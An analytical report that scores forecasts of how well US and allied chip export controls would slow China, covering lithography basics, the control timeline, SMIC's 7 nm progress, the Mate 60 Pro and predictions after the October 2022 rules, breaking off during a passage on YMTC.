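# How forecasts of export control effectiveness against China have fared

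## The controls, the technology and how to score a forecast

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before selling certain goods to certain buyers. Since 2019 the United States and allies such as the Netherlands and Japan have used export controls to restrict China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. US officials justify the policy on national security grounds because the chips train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models and are used in both military and commercial systems.

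Analysts, officials, chip executives and forecasting platforms have predicted how far the controls would hold China back. Some named a year by which China would make chips of a particular generation despite the controls. Others estimated how many chips it would make, or how good they would be. Enough of those years have now passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. That first requires defining what each forecast means, because "China can make 7 nm chips" may describe one laboratory sample or a factory producing millions, which can come years later.

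### How a chip is printed

A chipmaker builds chips in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine prints the pattern of each layer, much like a slide projector. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market for these machines, explains in *Lithography principles* that light passes through a mask that carries the pattern, and optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer's light-sensitive surface. The machine then shifts the wafer and prints the next copy. Other machines etch the pattern into the material beneath, and the cycle starts again for the next layer. At the end, the chipmaker cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The share of dies that work is the yield.

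The fineness of the pattern depends on a formula, which appears in ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation*:

$$CD = k_1 \cdot \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect. The coefficient k₁ covers many other factors in the process and has a physical lower limit of 0.25.

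Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The most capable of them are immersion DUV machines, in which a layer of water sits between the lens and the wafer. ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* gives their numerical aperture as 1.35; without the water, anything above 1 was impossible. With these numbers the formula yields 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. Factories stop a little short of that. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices*, which dates from about 2016, puts the limit at a half-pitch of 40 nm. (Pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so half of it is roughly the width of a line.)

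Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Lenses would absorb this light, so the machines focus it with mirrors. A current production machine prints a half-pitch of about 13 nm in a single exposure, according to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. That is three times finer than immersion DUV can print in one exposure. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it has never delivered one to China.

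### What a node label means

Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process, called a process node, with a number such as 7 nm or 5 nm. Smaller numbers mean newer generations. The numbers no longer give the size of any part of the chip, and one firm's 7 nm process may differ from another's.

China's leading contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), calls the successive processes beyond its 14 nm generation N+1, N+2 and N+3. Outside analysts assign the nanometre labels. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a phone processor that SMIC makes on N+3 for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, and classed the process as third-generation 7 nm. Its tightest metal wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, against 36 nm in the chips that Intel ships on 18A, a much more advanced process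 whose name suggests 1.8 nm. Ahmad and Wagner expressly deny that SMIC has overtaken Intel, although that measurement alone would suggest it.

Transistor density is a fairer measure. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* gives about 113 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and about 108 million for N6, an improved 7 nm process from Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. Even so, Ahmad and Wagner judge N+3 inferior to N6 in cost and process maturity. Scoring a forecast that China will reach "5 nm" therefore requires a reference point, which could be SMIC's label, an analyst's label or the density of a named TSMC process.

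### Reaching 7 nm without EUV

A chipmaker with only immersion DUV machines can make finer lines than one exposure allows by using multipatterning, which spreads the printing of one layer over several exposures or rounds of processing. In the simplest scheme, the factory prints and etches half of the lines, then prints and etches the other half in the gaps. Semiconductor Engineering reports that this reduces the pitch by 30%.

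Self-aligned patterning can place lines even closer together, with a single exposure for the lines. The factory prints coarse lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two narrow walls where each line stood. Doing this twice turns one line into four. Ahmad and Wagner reconstructed this sequence in N+3. SMIC appears to print lines at a pitch of 128 nm and end up with transistor fins, the upright slivers of silicon that carry the current, about 32 nm apart.

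Immersion DUV can reach a pitch of about 19 nm with this fourfold method, according to chentfred's *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*. So 7 nm is comfortably within range, as it was before any controls existed. *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, by the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, notes that TSMC and Intel have both made 7 nm products without EUV. TechInsights and the chip-industry site SemiWiki both consider 5 nm, and perhaps even 3 nm, physically possible by the same route.

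This route requires extra steps. ASML counted 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip with immersion DUV and 9 with EUV alone. In Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Fab Challenges*, Samuel Wang of the research firm Gartner separately counted more than 80 passes at 7 nm, compared with 50 at 28 nm. Wang expected a 7 nm factory to need $160 million of equipment for every 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, 60% more than at 28 nm. More passes also keep each wafer in the factory longer, so the same machines finish fewer wafers.

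Each extra step adds a chance of ruining the chip. Successive exposures have to line up, and a misalignment (an overlay error) can hurt performance or make the die unusable. Printing straight lines is the easy part, because the factory must also cut them at exact places and open contact holes between layers, both of which require more masks. Small risks compound over many steps. If each lithography step left, hypothetically, 99% of dies unharmed, 9 steps would leave 91% working and 34 steps only 71%.

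EUV is also expensive, so it is not always the better choice. Mark Phillips of Intel estimated in about 2016 that an EUV exposure was worth its cost only if it replaced at least three immersion masks, along with other steps. SemiWiki later argued, using 2021 cost estimates, that some forms of DUV multipatterning remain cheaper. Lacking EUV is therefore a modest handicap where two exposures are enough, but the handicap grows as features shrink. Below 7 nm, SemiWiki expects increasingly restrictive design rules and "spiraling costs". These might stop a commercial firm, but TechInsights notes that a state seeking self-sufficiency in chips could ignore the profit motive. A forecaster who considers only commercial viability may therefore underestimate what such a state will produce.

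### What an AI accelerator consists of

An AI accelerator is a chip for training or running AI models, such as the H100 from Nvidia, the American market leader, or Huawei's Ascend series. It is actually an assembly of parts, in which one or more processor dies do the arithmetic, mostly matrix multiplication. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's dies grew towards the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, until the company began joining several dies in one product with its Blackwell generation of 2024. Smaller dies also have higher yields, because a single defect ruins less silicon.

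Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor hold the data the model uses and deliver it fast enough to keep the processor busy. Advanced packaging joins dies and memory into one unit with very short, dense connections.

A shortage of any one component limits how many accelerators a country can make. Suppose its factories produce 1 million good dies a year and each accelerator needs two. That is enough dies for 500,000 accelerators, but if the country has enough HBM for only 300,000, it can make only 300,000. A forecaster who predicted the number of dies correctly but ignored HBM would overestimate accelerator output by two-thirds.

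US rules grade accelerators by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in the calculation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, the threshold in the first chip controls.

### The controls from 2019 to 2026

The controls began with Huawei. On 16 May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, put the company and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, a register of buyers that exporters need a special licence to supply. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) required a licence for every item subject to US export law, with a presumption of denial.

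US diplomacy ended EUV sales to China the same year. The Dutch government had licensed ASML to sell one machine, worth $150 million, to a Chinese customer that press accounts identified as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that US officials looked for a way to block the deal but found that American parts made up less than 25% of the machine's value, too little to give them jurisdiction. They lobbied the Dutch instead. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the Netherlands did not renew it.

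Huawei designed its own processors but had TSMC manufacture them. It lost that supplier in late 2020, according to Ahmad and Wagner. The US could restrict what a Taiwanese factory sold to Huawei because its foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods that foreign plants make with American technology.

BIS added SMIC to the Entity List on 18 December 2020, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70+ entities to Entity List, including many in China*. The terms were milder than Huawei's. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. BIS would decide everything else case by case. Immersion DUV machines are hard to call uniquely required because they serve older nodes as well as newer ones.

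On 7 October 2022 the United States moved from listing companies to restricting China as a whole. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the rules covered advanced chips, manufacturing equipment and know-how. They controlled a chip if it had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and a data connection of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly identical to its best chips but had slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules on 17 October 2023 and barred those too. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), though Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the old HBM2 standard generally remains exportable while newer ones do not.

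Dutch rules on immersion DUV took effect more slowly. The most advanced models, the NXT:2000i and its successors, have needed a Dutch export licence since 1 September 2023 (ASML, *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement*). A year later, the Netherlands took over licensing of two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, from the United States (ASML, *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement*, 2024). CSIS reports that Chinese chipmakers bought Dutch and Japanese equipment heavily before the allied rules took full effect. A control can therefore start to have an effect well after it is announced.

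In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. In May the Trump administration declined to enforce it. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved customers abroad in return for 25% of the proceeds. Until then, one of the best chips Nvidia could offer them was the H20, a weaker chip it had designed mainly for export. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's best chip had 23.6 times the TPP of its best exportable chip before the approval, and 3.54 times afterward.

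The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a barrier to Chinese use of American chips through data centres in third countries. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are bound for a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, the equivalent of 2,500 chips at the 2022 threshold. The rule also narrows the ways in which a contract chipmaker can show that a Chinese customer's design falls outside the controls, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

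TSMC had relied on such a check. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the company has now halted affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, and that it generally limits those customers to 28 nm and 40 nm processes without HBM or advanced packaging. One source told the reporters that some Chinese AI chip designers had kept access to TSMC's 7 nm technology until then. A Chinese accelerator on the market before November 2026 is therefore not, by itself, proof of what Chinese factories can produce.

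### Five milestone levels

A claim that China "makes" a certain chip can refer to five different achievements:

- First working chip: at least one chip functions. A teardown or a credible company announcement can establish this.
- Product on sale: customers can buy the chip, or a device that contains it.
- Volume production: output reaches a stated quantity. Forecasters seldom state one.
- Viable yield: enough dies work for production to pay its way, or to cost no more than the state is willing to cover.
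- Production without foreign tools: every machine on the line is Chinese.

When TechInsights analysed SMIC's first 7 nm product in *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, it distinguished making a working chip from producing it in volume, and expected production capability to be "very limited". The analyst Samirul Ariff Othman applied the same distinction to China's domestic lithography machines. Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, quotes him as saying that the challenge has moved on from "can China build one?" to reliable manufacture and competitive yields. These levels are not always reached in the same order, because a subsidised factory can reach volume production at a yield that no commercial firm would tolerate.

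An invented example shows how much a forecast's score depends on the level. Suppose a forecaster predicted in January 2020 that some country would be "making 7 nm chips" by 1 January 2024, and events then ran as follows.

| Milestone level | Date reached | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First working chip | 1 January 2022 | −24 months |
| Product on sale | 1 July 2023 | −6 months |
| Volume production | 1 January 2024 | 0 |
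| Viable yield | 1 July 2025 | +18 months |
| Production without foreign tools | Not by 1 December 2026 | At least +35 months |

The forecaster was exactly right about volume production, underestimated the country by two years on the first working chip, and overestimated it by a year and a half on yield. The forecast's original wording often shows which row applies. "Mass-produce" points to volume production, and "be able to make" points to a first working chip. When the wording is ambiguous, the honest approach is to report the error for each level it could mean, because a scorer who picks one afterwards can make almost any forecaster look good or bad.

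### Signed error and forecasts that are still open

The right-hand column of the table shows the signed error, which is the actual date minus the forecast date. The error is negative if China was faster than forecast and positive if it was slower. The sign shows whether a group of forecasts tended to be too early or too late. Forecasts can miss widely without leaning either way, as when errors of −24 and +24 months average zero. The actual date is often uncertain because a chip may ship for months before outsiders identify it, and in such cases the error is a range.

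If a forecast says China will reach a milestone in 2030 and China has already reached it by December 2026, the error is negative by more than three years. If China has not reached it by then, the forecast is open, neither a hit nor a miss. Open forecasts should stay in the tally, labeled as open. Leaving them out would exaggerate how often people underestimated China, because the only forecasts for 2030 that anyone can score today are those in which China came early. When a forecast's date has passed and China still hasn't reached the milestone, the error is at least the time elapsed since that date.

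Some predictions give no date, so a signed error can't be calculated for them. For example, industry insiders quoted by CSIS thought it "not likely to happen in the foreseeable future" that China would build EUV-class machinery entirely at home. If China succeeded, that would count against their prediction. Probabilities, such as "a 30% chance by 2027", need a different measure, the Brier score.

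### Ability and effect

"China will mass-produce 5 nm chips by 2025" is a forecast of ability, which can be checked against what happens. "The controls will set China back five years" is a forecast of effect, and checking it also requires knowing what would have happened without the controls, which nobody observed. Suppose China reaches a milestone in 2026. If it would otherwise have reached it in 2021, the controls delayed it by five years, but if it would otherwise have reached it in 2025, they delayed it by only one. CSIS called the idea that the United States and its allies can significantly slow China's chipmaking "a hypothesis—nothing more".

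Measurements that look like evidence of the controls' effect often capture something narrower. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated the 23.6-fold gap from what Nvidia may export, assuming that no company outside US control sells a comparable chip. Comparing SMIC's N+3 process with TSMC's N6 comes closer to measuring the controls' effect, because the two have similar density and only TSMC was free to buy the best equipment. The comparison indicates how much more complex and harder to control a process is without EUV, but not how many years SMIC lost.

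A claim about what a company can do may also depend on an unstated condition. When BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, a Commerce Department official told reporters that to reach production at 10 nm and below "they certainly would need a U.S. tool" (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC*, 2020). SMIC later made 7 nm chips, which a source cited by CSIS attributed to its continued access to ASML's DUV machines and to critical tools from American suppliers. If that account is correct, the official was right about what SMIC needed, but the listing failed to cut off its access to U.S. tools.

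## The 7 nm chip

On SMIC's quarterly earnings call, scheduled for 14 February 2020 (SMIC, 2020), co-chief executive Liang Mong-Song said that the company had taped out a first design on N+1, the generation after its 14 nm process, in late 2019. (To tape out a chip is to send its finished design to the factory.) He said that customers were testing the result and that he expected "limited production" in the last quarter of 2020, according to the transcript in Alpha Spread's *Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp*.

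Liang told a bank analyst that N+1 came very close to TSMC's and Samsung's 7 nm processes in power use and chip size but fell short in speed. It was 20% faster than SMIC's 14 nm process, whereas he put the market benchmark for 7 nm at about a 35% improvement. SMIC had designed N+1 for cheap chips, and it used about ten fewer masks than an ordinary 7 nm process. A faster version, N+2, would follow. Liang did not plan to use EUV for either process, but SMIC would move a few N+2 layers onto an EUV machine if one became available.

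The trade press repeated this with changes. Shilov (2020), in *SMIC Details Its N+1 Process Technology*, reported on 23 March that SMIC did not regard N+1 as a 7 nm technology. Shilov kept the late 2020 schedule but described it as "risk production", meaning early wafers that a factory runs to find problems before it commits to volume, and inferred that volume production would follow in 2021 or 2022. The article also stated that N+2 would use EUV, the opposite of what Liang had told investors five weeks earlier. Van Gerven, in *SMIC to start 7nm production in Q4*, relayed reports from Asian news outlets that small-scale 7 nm production would begin by the end of 2020, but added an objection from EE Times that the label was generous and that N+1 was really an improved 14 nm process.

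By autumn 2020 the plan seemed to be on course. In October the chip-design company Innosilicon announced that it had taped out and tested a first chip on N+1, according to Gizmochina's *SMIC commences small-scale trial production of its second-gen N+1 process* (2020). That meets the lowest milestone level, a first working chip. On 12 November Liang told investors that N+1 was entering small-volume risk production. The United States had by then begun to restrict SMIC's suppliers, and some machines were two months late, but Liang described the effect on technology development as "very limited", according to Alpha Spread's transcript of the call.

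### Forecasts around the blacklisting

The market-research firm TrendForce published the most specific outside forecast on 7 December 2020, days after the Pentagon put SMIC on a list of Chinese military companies. *China's Semiconductor Progress to Be Impacted Once Again* (2020) gave 2021 as the planned year for mass production on SMIC's N+1 process. TrendForce expected mass production in 2022 on N+2, which it equated with TSMC's 7 nm process. Both dates depended on SMIC's ability to obtain American equipment and technology.

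About a week later, a boardroom dispute made more of SMIC's plans public. On 9 December, Liang learned by telephone that Chiang Shang-yi, a former superior at TSMC, was about to become SMIC's vice chairman. He responded with a letter of resignation that soon circulated online, and SMIC's shares fell almost 10%, according to Fortune's *Shares of China’s chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020). In the letter, translated in full in Zafar's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, Liang wrote that N+1 had entered mass production and that SMIC had finished developing 7 nm, with risk production to start in April 2021.

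Because the letter lists N+1 and 7 nm separately, "7 nm" presumably means N+2. Liang also claimed more progress on N+1 in the letter than he had reported to investors a month before, when the process was only entering risk production. He was defending three years of his work to a board that had just passed him over, which gave him a strong incentive to overstate his progress.

Zafar predicted that if Liang left, China would find it extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to develop advanced processes under sanctions. But Liang withdrew the resignation and stayed on as co-chief executive, Verdict later reported.

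On 18 December the Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List. SMIC said this would hardly affect short-term operations but would have a "material adverse effect" on its research and factory-building at 10 nm, according to Asia Financial's *US Entity List inclusion a potential blessing for SMIC*. Analysts quoted in the article expected the listing to push SMIC towards older, more profitable technologies, and several recommended the shares. By 31 December industry analysts considered this shift "all but certain", according to Caixin Global's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020).

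Policy researchers were more interested in how far SMIC could get without EUV. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a January paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Khan (2021) judged that the Dutch refusal to license EUV machines limited China's factories to the 7 nm node, but gave no date for when they would reach it. Khan thought this limit was too lenient and urged the Netherlands and Japan to withhold immersion DUV machines as well.

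The China technology analyst Paul Triolo predicted a much less advanced limit. His early 2021 essay in American Affairs, *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry*, predicted that Chinese manufacturing would be "essentially frozen at around fourteen nanometers" if the United States kept blocking EUV. Triolo acknowledged that SMIC could use its existing DUV machines to reach 7 nm in some layers, but he expected it to have major difficulty keeping yields commercially viable. He and Khan therefore agreed about the technology, but Khan was asking what DUV machines could print at all, while Triolo was asking what a company could produce profitably.

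SMIC stopped giving dates. On its February 2021 call, which Liang did not host, the company said that its most advanced lines were underused and that any expansion would need export licences. According to Alpha Spread's transcript, it promised further work on its "second-generation" process but gave no schedule.

### A Bitcoin miner from SMIC

In July 2022 TechInsights reported finding a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine called MinerVa. The last SMIC process TechInsights had examined was 14 nm. The new chip's structures were small enough to count as 7 nm. Analysts who take a chip apart can measure its structures and identify its materials, but they cannot tell which machines made it.

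SMIC was making 7 nm chips before the first one was discovered. Hogan (2023) reports in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress* that TechInsights concluded SMIC had been able to produce at 7 nm since 2021, two years after it reached 14 nm. TSMC and Samsung both took longer to get from 14 nm to 7 nm. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* places SMIC's first 7 nm sales no later than July 2022 and possibly as early as July 2021. This one-year uncertainty affects every score below.

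A mining chip is an easy first product. CSIS notes that it is simpler to manufacture than a phone processor because it does not need dense on-chip memory (SRAM). CSIS also thinks SMIC could not make more complex 7 nm chips in 2021 because it lacked practice with machines it already owned. If so, SMIC would learn to make them in time without any further imports.

### The Mate 60 Pro

A chip that was harder to make, the Kirin 9000S, went on sale on 29 August 2023 in Huawei's new phone, the Mate 60 Pro. Huawei designed the chip, and SMIC made it on its N+2 process. It combined the main processor and a 5G modem on a single die.

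Two weeks later, in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) judged N+2 "a true 7nm process in terms of density", although its individual pitches differ from those TSMC chose in 2018. They also compared a small processor core, Arm's A510, in the Kirin and in a 2022 Qualcomm chip. The two cores performed about equally well for the power they used, even though Samsung had made the Qualcomm chip on a nominally more advanced process. Patel and colleagues partly attributed this to Samsung's own troubles. Across a range of tests, the Kirin matched Qualcomm chips that were one to two years old.

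Nobody outside SMIC knew the yield. Patel and colleagues say pundits put it at 10%, and they call that figure nonsense. Hogan cites research firms that estimated less than 50%, while TechInsights thought it was above 50% because the chips it had examined were in good condition. Hogan puts the industry norm at 90% or more.

Patel and colleagues had heard from sources in China that N+2's defect density, D₀, was about 0.14. If that means defects per square centimetre, as is usual, the simplest yield model turns it into a percentage:

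$$Y = e^{-A \cdot D_0}$$

Y is the yield and A is the area of the die. A die of 1 square centimetre, a plausible size for a phone chip, would yield e^(−0.14), or 87%. A 50% yield at that size would require a defect density five times as high, and a 10% yield one sixteen times as high. A larger area lowers the yield in the same way, so at the original defect density a die of 8 square centimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can expose at once, would yield only 33%. A process that is good enough for phone chips may therefore be poor for large AI chips.

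The figure of 0.14 is hearsay, as Patel and colleagues admit, and it doesn't account for chips that work but run too slowly or too hot. In support, they note that the transistors and lower wiring look clean and uniform in TechInsights' images, which would be unusual in a process that ruins most of its chips. Posts on Chinese forums also suggested that performance varied little from phone to phone. A maker with poor yields usually has to accept weaker chips, so buyers would notice more variation. Both observations are evidence against a yield of 10%, but they can't distinguish a yield of 50% from one of 87%.

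The evidence on how many chips SMIC could make was no firmer. Hogan inferred that supply was small because the phone sold out almost at once, but strong demand could also explain that. Hogan also cited analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, who believed SMIC could make only a "very small" quantity and suspected that some of the phones contained old TSMC chips from Huawei's stockpile. CSIS reported Huawei's revised sales projections, which implied about 20 million phones with the new chip in 2023, and analysts close to its suppliers expected up to 60 million in 2024. A teardown of a few phones could not confirm or refute these forecasts.

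US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China when the phone appeared, and Chinese state media presented it as proof that American "extreme suppression" had failed. Hogan writes that the teardown caused panic in Washington. Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House select committee on China, called for an end to all US technology exports to Huawei and SMIC. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in October.

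The alarm made sense because, according to CSIS, the earlier controls had explicitly aimed to keep Huawei and SMIC from making chips more advanced than 10 nm and from producing 5G chips. The Kirin 9000S was a 7 nm 5G chip. Patel and colleagues concluded from the chip that the controls were plainly failing, while Hogan saw a win for the United States because SMIC was still struggling to scale up a process it had before the October 2022 rules. CSIS cautioned that a control can miss some of its aims and still be useful. SMIC was in any case well behind the leading chipmakers. TechInsights put the lag at four years in 2023, according to its publication *The Chip Insider*.

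### How far off the forecasts were

The table scores each forecast against the milestone levels that can be dated from the evidence. Errors are measured in months from the end of the predicted period, and an event within that period has an error of zero.

| Forecast | Claim | Evidence | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang on SMIC's call, February 2020 | Limited production on N+1 in the last quarter of 2020 | SMIC reported risk production in November 2020; product on sale between July 2021 and July 2022 | 0 by SMIC's account; +7 to +19 for a product on sale |
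| Shilov, March 2020 | Volume production on N+1 in 2021 or 2022 | Product on sale between July 2021 and July 2022; volume unproven | 0 for a product on sale |
| TrendForce, December 2020 | Mass production on N+1 in 2021 | As above | 0 to +7 for a product on sale |
| TrendForce, December 2020 | Mass production on N+2 in 2022 | Phone on sale in August 2023 | +8 for a product on sale |
| Liang's letter, December 2020 | Risk production of 7 nm in April 2021 | Start of N+2 risk production unknown; phone on sale in August 2023 | At most +28 |
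| Khan, January 2021 | 7 nm is the limit without EUV | SMIC reached 7 nm without EUV | No date to score |
| American Affairs, early 2021 | Frozen near 14 nm without EUV | 7 nm product on sale between July 2021 and July 2022 | No date to score; wrong about a product on sale |

TrendForce's error on N+2 is probably smaller than it looks, because SMIC must have made the chips some time before Huawei sold the phones. If the forecast is judged by mass production, the error may be larger, since one phone launch does not establish that SMIC had reached it. The range for Liang's letter is wide because risk production happens inside the factory, and outsiders see only the product, which can follow a year or more later.

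None of the five dated forecasts in the table has a negative error, so on average they expected slightly too much of SMIC. But all five repeat or adapt SMIC's own plan, so they amount to little more than one independent forecast, made by SMIC itself. Triolo's sceptical essay proved wrong within about a year and a half, because SMIC sold 7 nm chips even though EUV stayed blocked. The essay gave no date for 7 nm, so an average of signed errors would leave out the table's clearest case of underestimating China.

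Triolo's forecast fares better when judged on viable yield. If the lower estimates from 2023 were right, SMIC was making 7 nm chips at yields painfully low for a commercial firm, much as the essay had warned. The essay was wrong to treat that as a freeze.

### Whether anyone expected it

SMIC's plan to make 7 nm chips was public long before the Mate 60 Pro, despite the panic in Washington when the phone appeared. Three and a half years earlier, SMIC had described its N+1 and N+2 processes to investors, including how close N+1 came to 7 nm and that neither process depended on EUV. TrendForce had matched N+2 to TSMC's 7 nm process, and its forecast was eight months off the phone's release. Analysys Mason's *China’s accelerated bid for semiconductor self-sufficiency will have a global impact* (2021) said "all eyes" were on N+1 because of its similarity to 7 nm. Many observers doubted, however,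 that SMIC could carry out the plan under sanctions.

Some of that doubt came from the label, because SMIC denied that N+1 was a 7 nm process. Khan estimates that each new node roughly doubles transistor density, so a 7 nm chip, two nodes beyond 14 nm, should be about four times as dense. SMIC advertised a 63% cut in the area of logic circuits, which makes them about 2.7 times as dense (1/0.37). By that rule, N+1 fell between nodes. SMIC's denial had rested mainly on speed, but TechInsights later classed the process by the size of its features. A process that SMIC had declined to call 7 nm could therefore surprise observers when it was identified as 7 nm two years later.

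The confusion about EUV did more damage. Readers who relied on Shilov's article would have concluded that N+2 could not proceed once the Netherlands refused the machine, but Liang's answer on the February call showed that it could.

SMIC also looked unlikely to advance quickly. Its 14 nm process brought in only 1% of wafer revenue in the quarter before Liang announced N+1. During 2020 it cut its planned capital spending from $6.7 billion to $5.9 billion, partly because American equipment was arriving late. Caixin Global's *Key Researcher Leaves Chinese Mainland's Leading Chipmaker* (2021) reported in July that SMIC had cut its research staff by 8% since 2019 and was losing a senior researcher. The article described 7 nm mass production as a goal SMIC was still spending money to reach. If the earliest date in CSIS's range is right, SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips that month.

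After SMIC was added to the Entity List, its public statements focused on the harm to its advanced research, and it never promoted its 7 nm process. One reason may be that its capacity was very limited, as TechInsights suspected. Another is probably that SMIC was still seeking American export licences and had little to gain from advertising a 7 nm product. The controls may therefore have given SMIC a reason to stay quiet, and forecasters who took its silence for a lack of progress may have misread it.

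Some specialists never thought the chip was remarkable. By 2018, TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips using multipatterning instead of EUV, and Huawei, one of its first customers, was selling phones with 7 nm processors by the end of that year. Patel and colleagues identify the lithography machine TSMC used as ASML's NXT:1980i and point out that Chinese factories could still import it in September 2023. Hogan calls the significance of the Mate 60 Pro "greatly overstated" because China had been well on its way to 7 nm before the 2022 controls.

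This argument refutes any claim that 7 nm was out of reach without EUV, which is why Khan's ceiling held up better than Triolo's freeze. It does not alone show that SMIC would reach 7 nm by 2021 or 2022, because TSMC had a more experienced workforce and unrestricted access to suppliers. Forecasters did have a few reasons to believe in SMIC in particular. Liang had helped Samsung jump directly from 28 nm to 14 nm and had brought some 200 engineers to SMIC, according to Zafar. Innosilicon's test chip had worked in October 2020. SMIC was also copying a process already known to work, which is faster than inventing one.

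The remaining factor was the supply of American equipment, on which TrendForce had made its dates conditional. The Entity List decision looked more restrictive than it was. Industry sources told CSIS that more than 90% of the equipment for 14 nm can sometimes be reused for 10 nm and below, so few machines met the listing's test of being "uniquely required" at those nodes. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for companies supplying SMIC. It began to refuse nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced plants only after August 2021. By then the first 7 nm chips may already have been on sale, and N+2 had been in development for at least a year and a half.

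## Predictions of what the October 2022 controls would do

SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips on 7 October 2022, when the United States extended its controls from listed companies to China as a whole. The new rules therefore threatened working factories as well as planned ones. Some commentators expected advanced chipmaking in China to stop. Others expected it to fall further behind each year, and still others expected it to benefit eventually because Chinese firms would have to replace their American suppliers.

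### Forecasts of collapse

The most alarming forecasts concerned people. The rules required "US persons", including American citizens living in China, to obtain a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. In mid-October a Twitter user called @lidangzzz wrote that every American executive and engineer in Chinese chipmaking had resigned in a single day. The thread, which *Biden's Tech War Goes Nuclear* (2022) reproduces in part, described the industry as "reduced to zero overnight", with "no chance of survival". Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, translated it and added a summary of his own, "industry-wide decapitation", according to a forum post titled *Is Biden wrecking the Chinese semi-conductor industry?*

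The research firm IDTechEx was more measured. According to the electronics news site Evertiq, the firm noted reports of resignations at several Chinese chipmakers and expected SMIC and two memory makers, YMTC and CXMT, to suffer most.

In *US restricts GPU sales to China*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer Gwern explained how a collapse might unfold. Chip firms depend on one another, so each bankruptcy would endanger the next firm. Once the engineers had scattered and creditors had sold the machines, rebuilding would mean almost starting from scratch. Gwern also expected Chinese AI research to stagnate at the scale of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model.

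About five weeks later Gwern reviewed the evidence. TSMC had halted shipments to the Chinese chip designer Biren, which was cutting a third of its staff, and venture capital for chip firms had dried up. Nothing had collapsed, but Gwern argued that this proved little, because firms can survive on cash and stockpiled parts for a long time before failing. That argument was fair after five weeks but is much weaker after four years. Gwern had also been puzzled that Beijing seemed unwilling to rescue the industry. In December Reuters reported plans for a $143 billion support package, and Gwern added that firms with that much help ought to survive.

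Another participant in the discussion thought that, whatever China did, it had less than a 1% chance of having a world-leading chip factory within ten years and less than a 5% chance within twenty. Both forecasts are still open.

### The memory maker that was supposed to leave the market

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is China's largest producer of NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. In 3D NAND, manufacturers stack memory cells in layers, and more layers store more data on the same area of silicon. The October rules restricted equipment for making NAND with 128 layers or more. Apple had already approved YMTC's 128-layer chips for iPhones but put its plan to use them on hold. According to press reports that Gwern collected, YMTC warned China's industry ministry that its future might be in jeopardy. In December, after the Commerce Department put the company on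 the Entity List, a YMTC engineer told reporters that "our fate is all but sealed".

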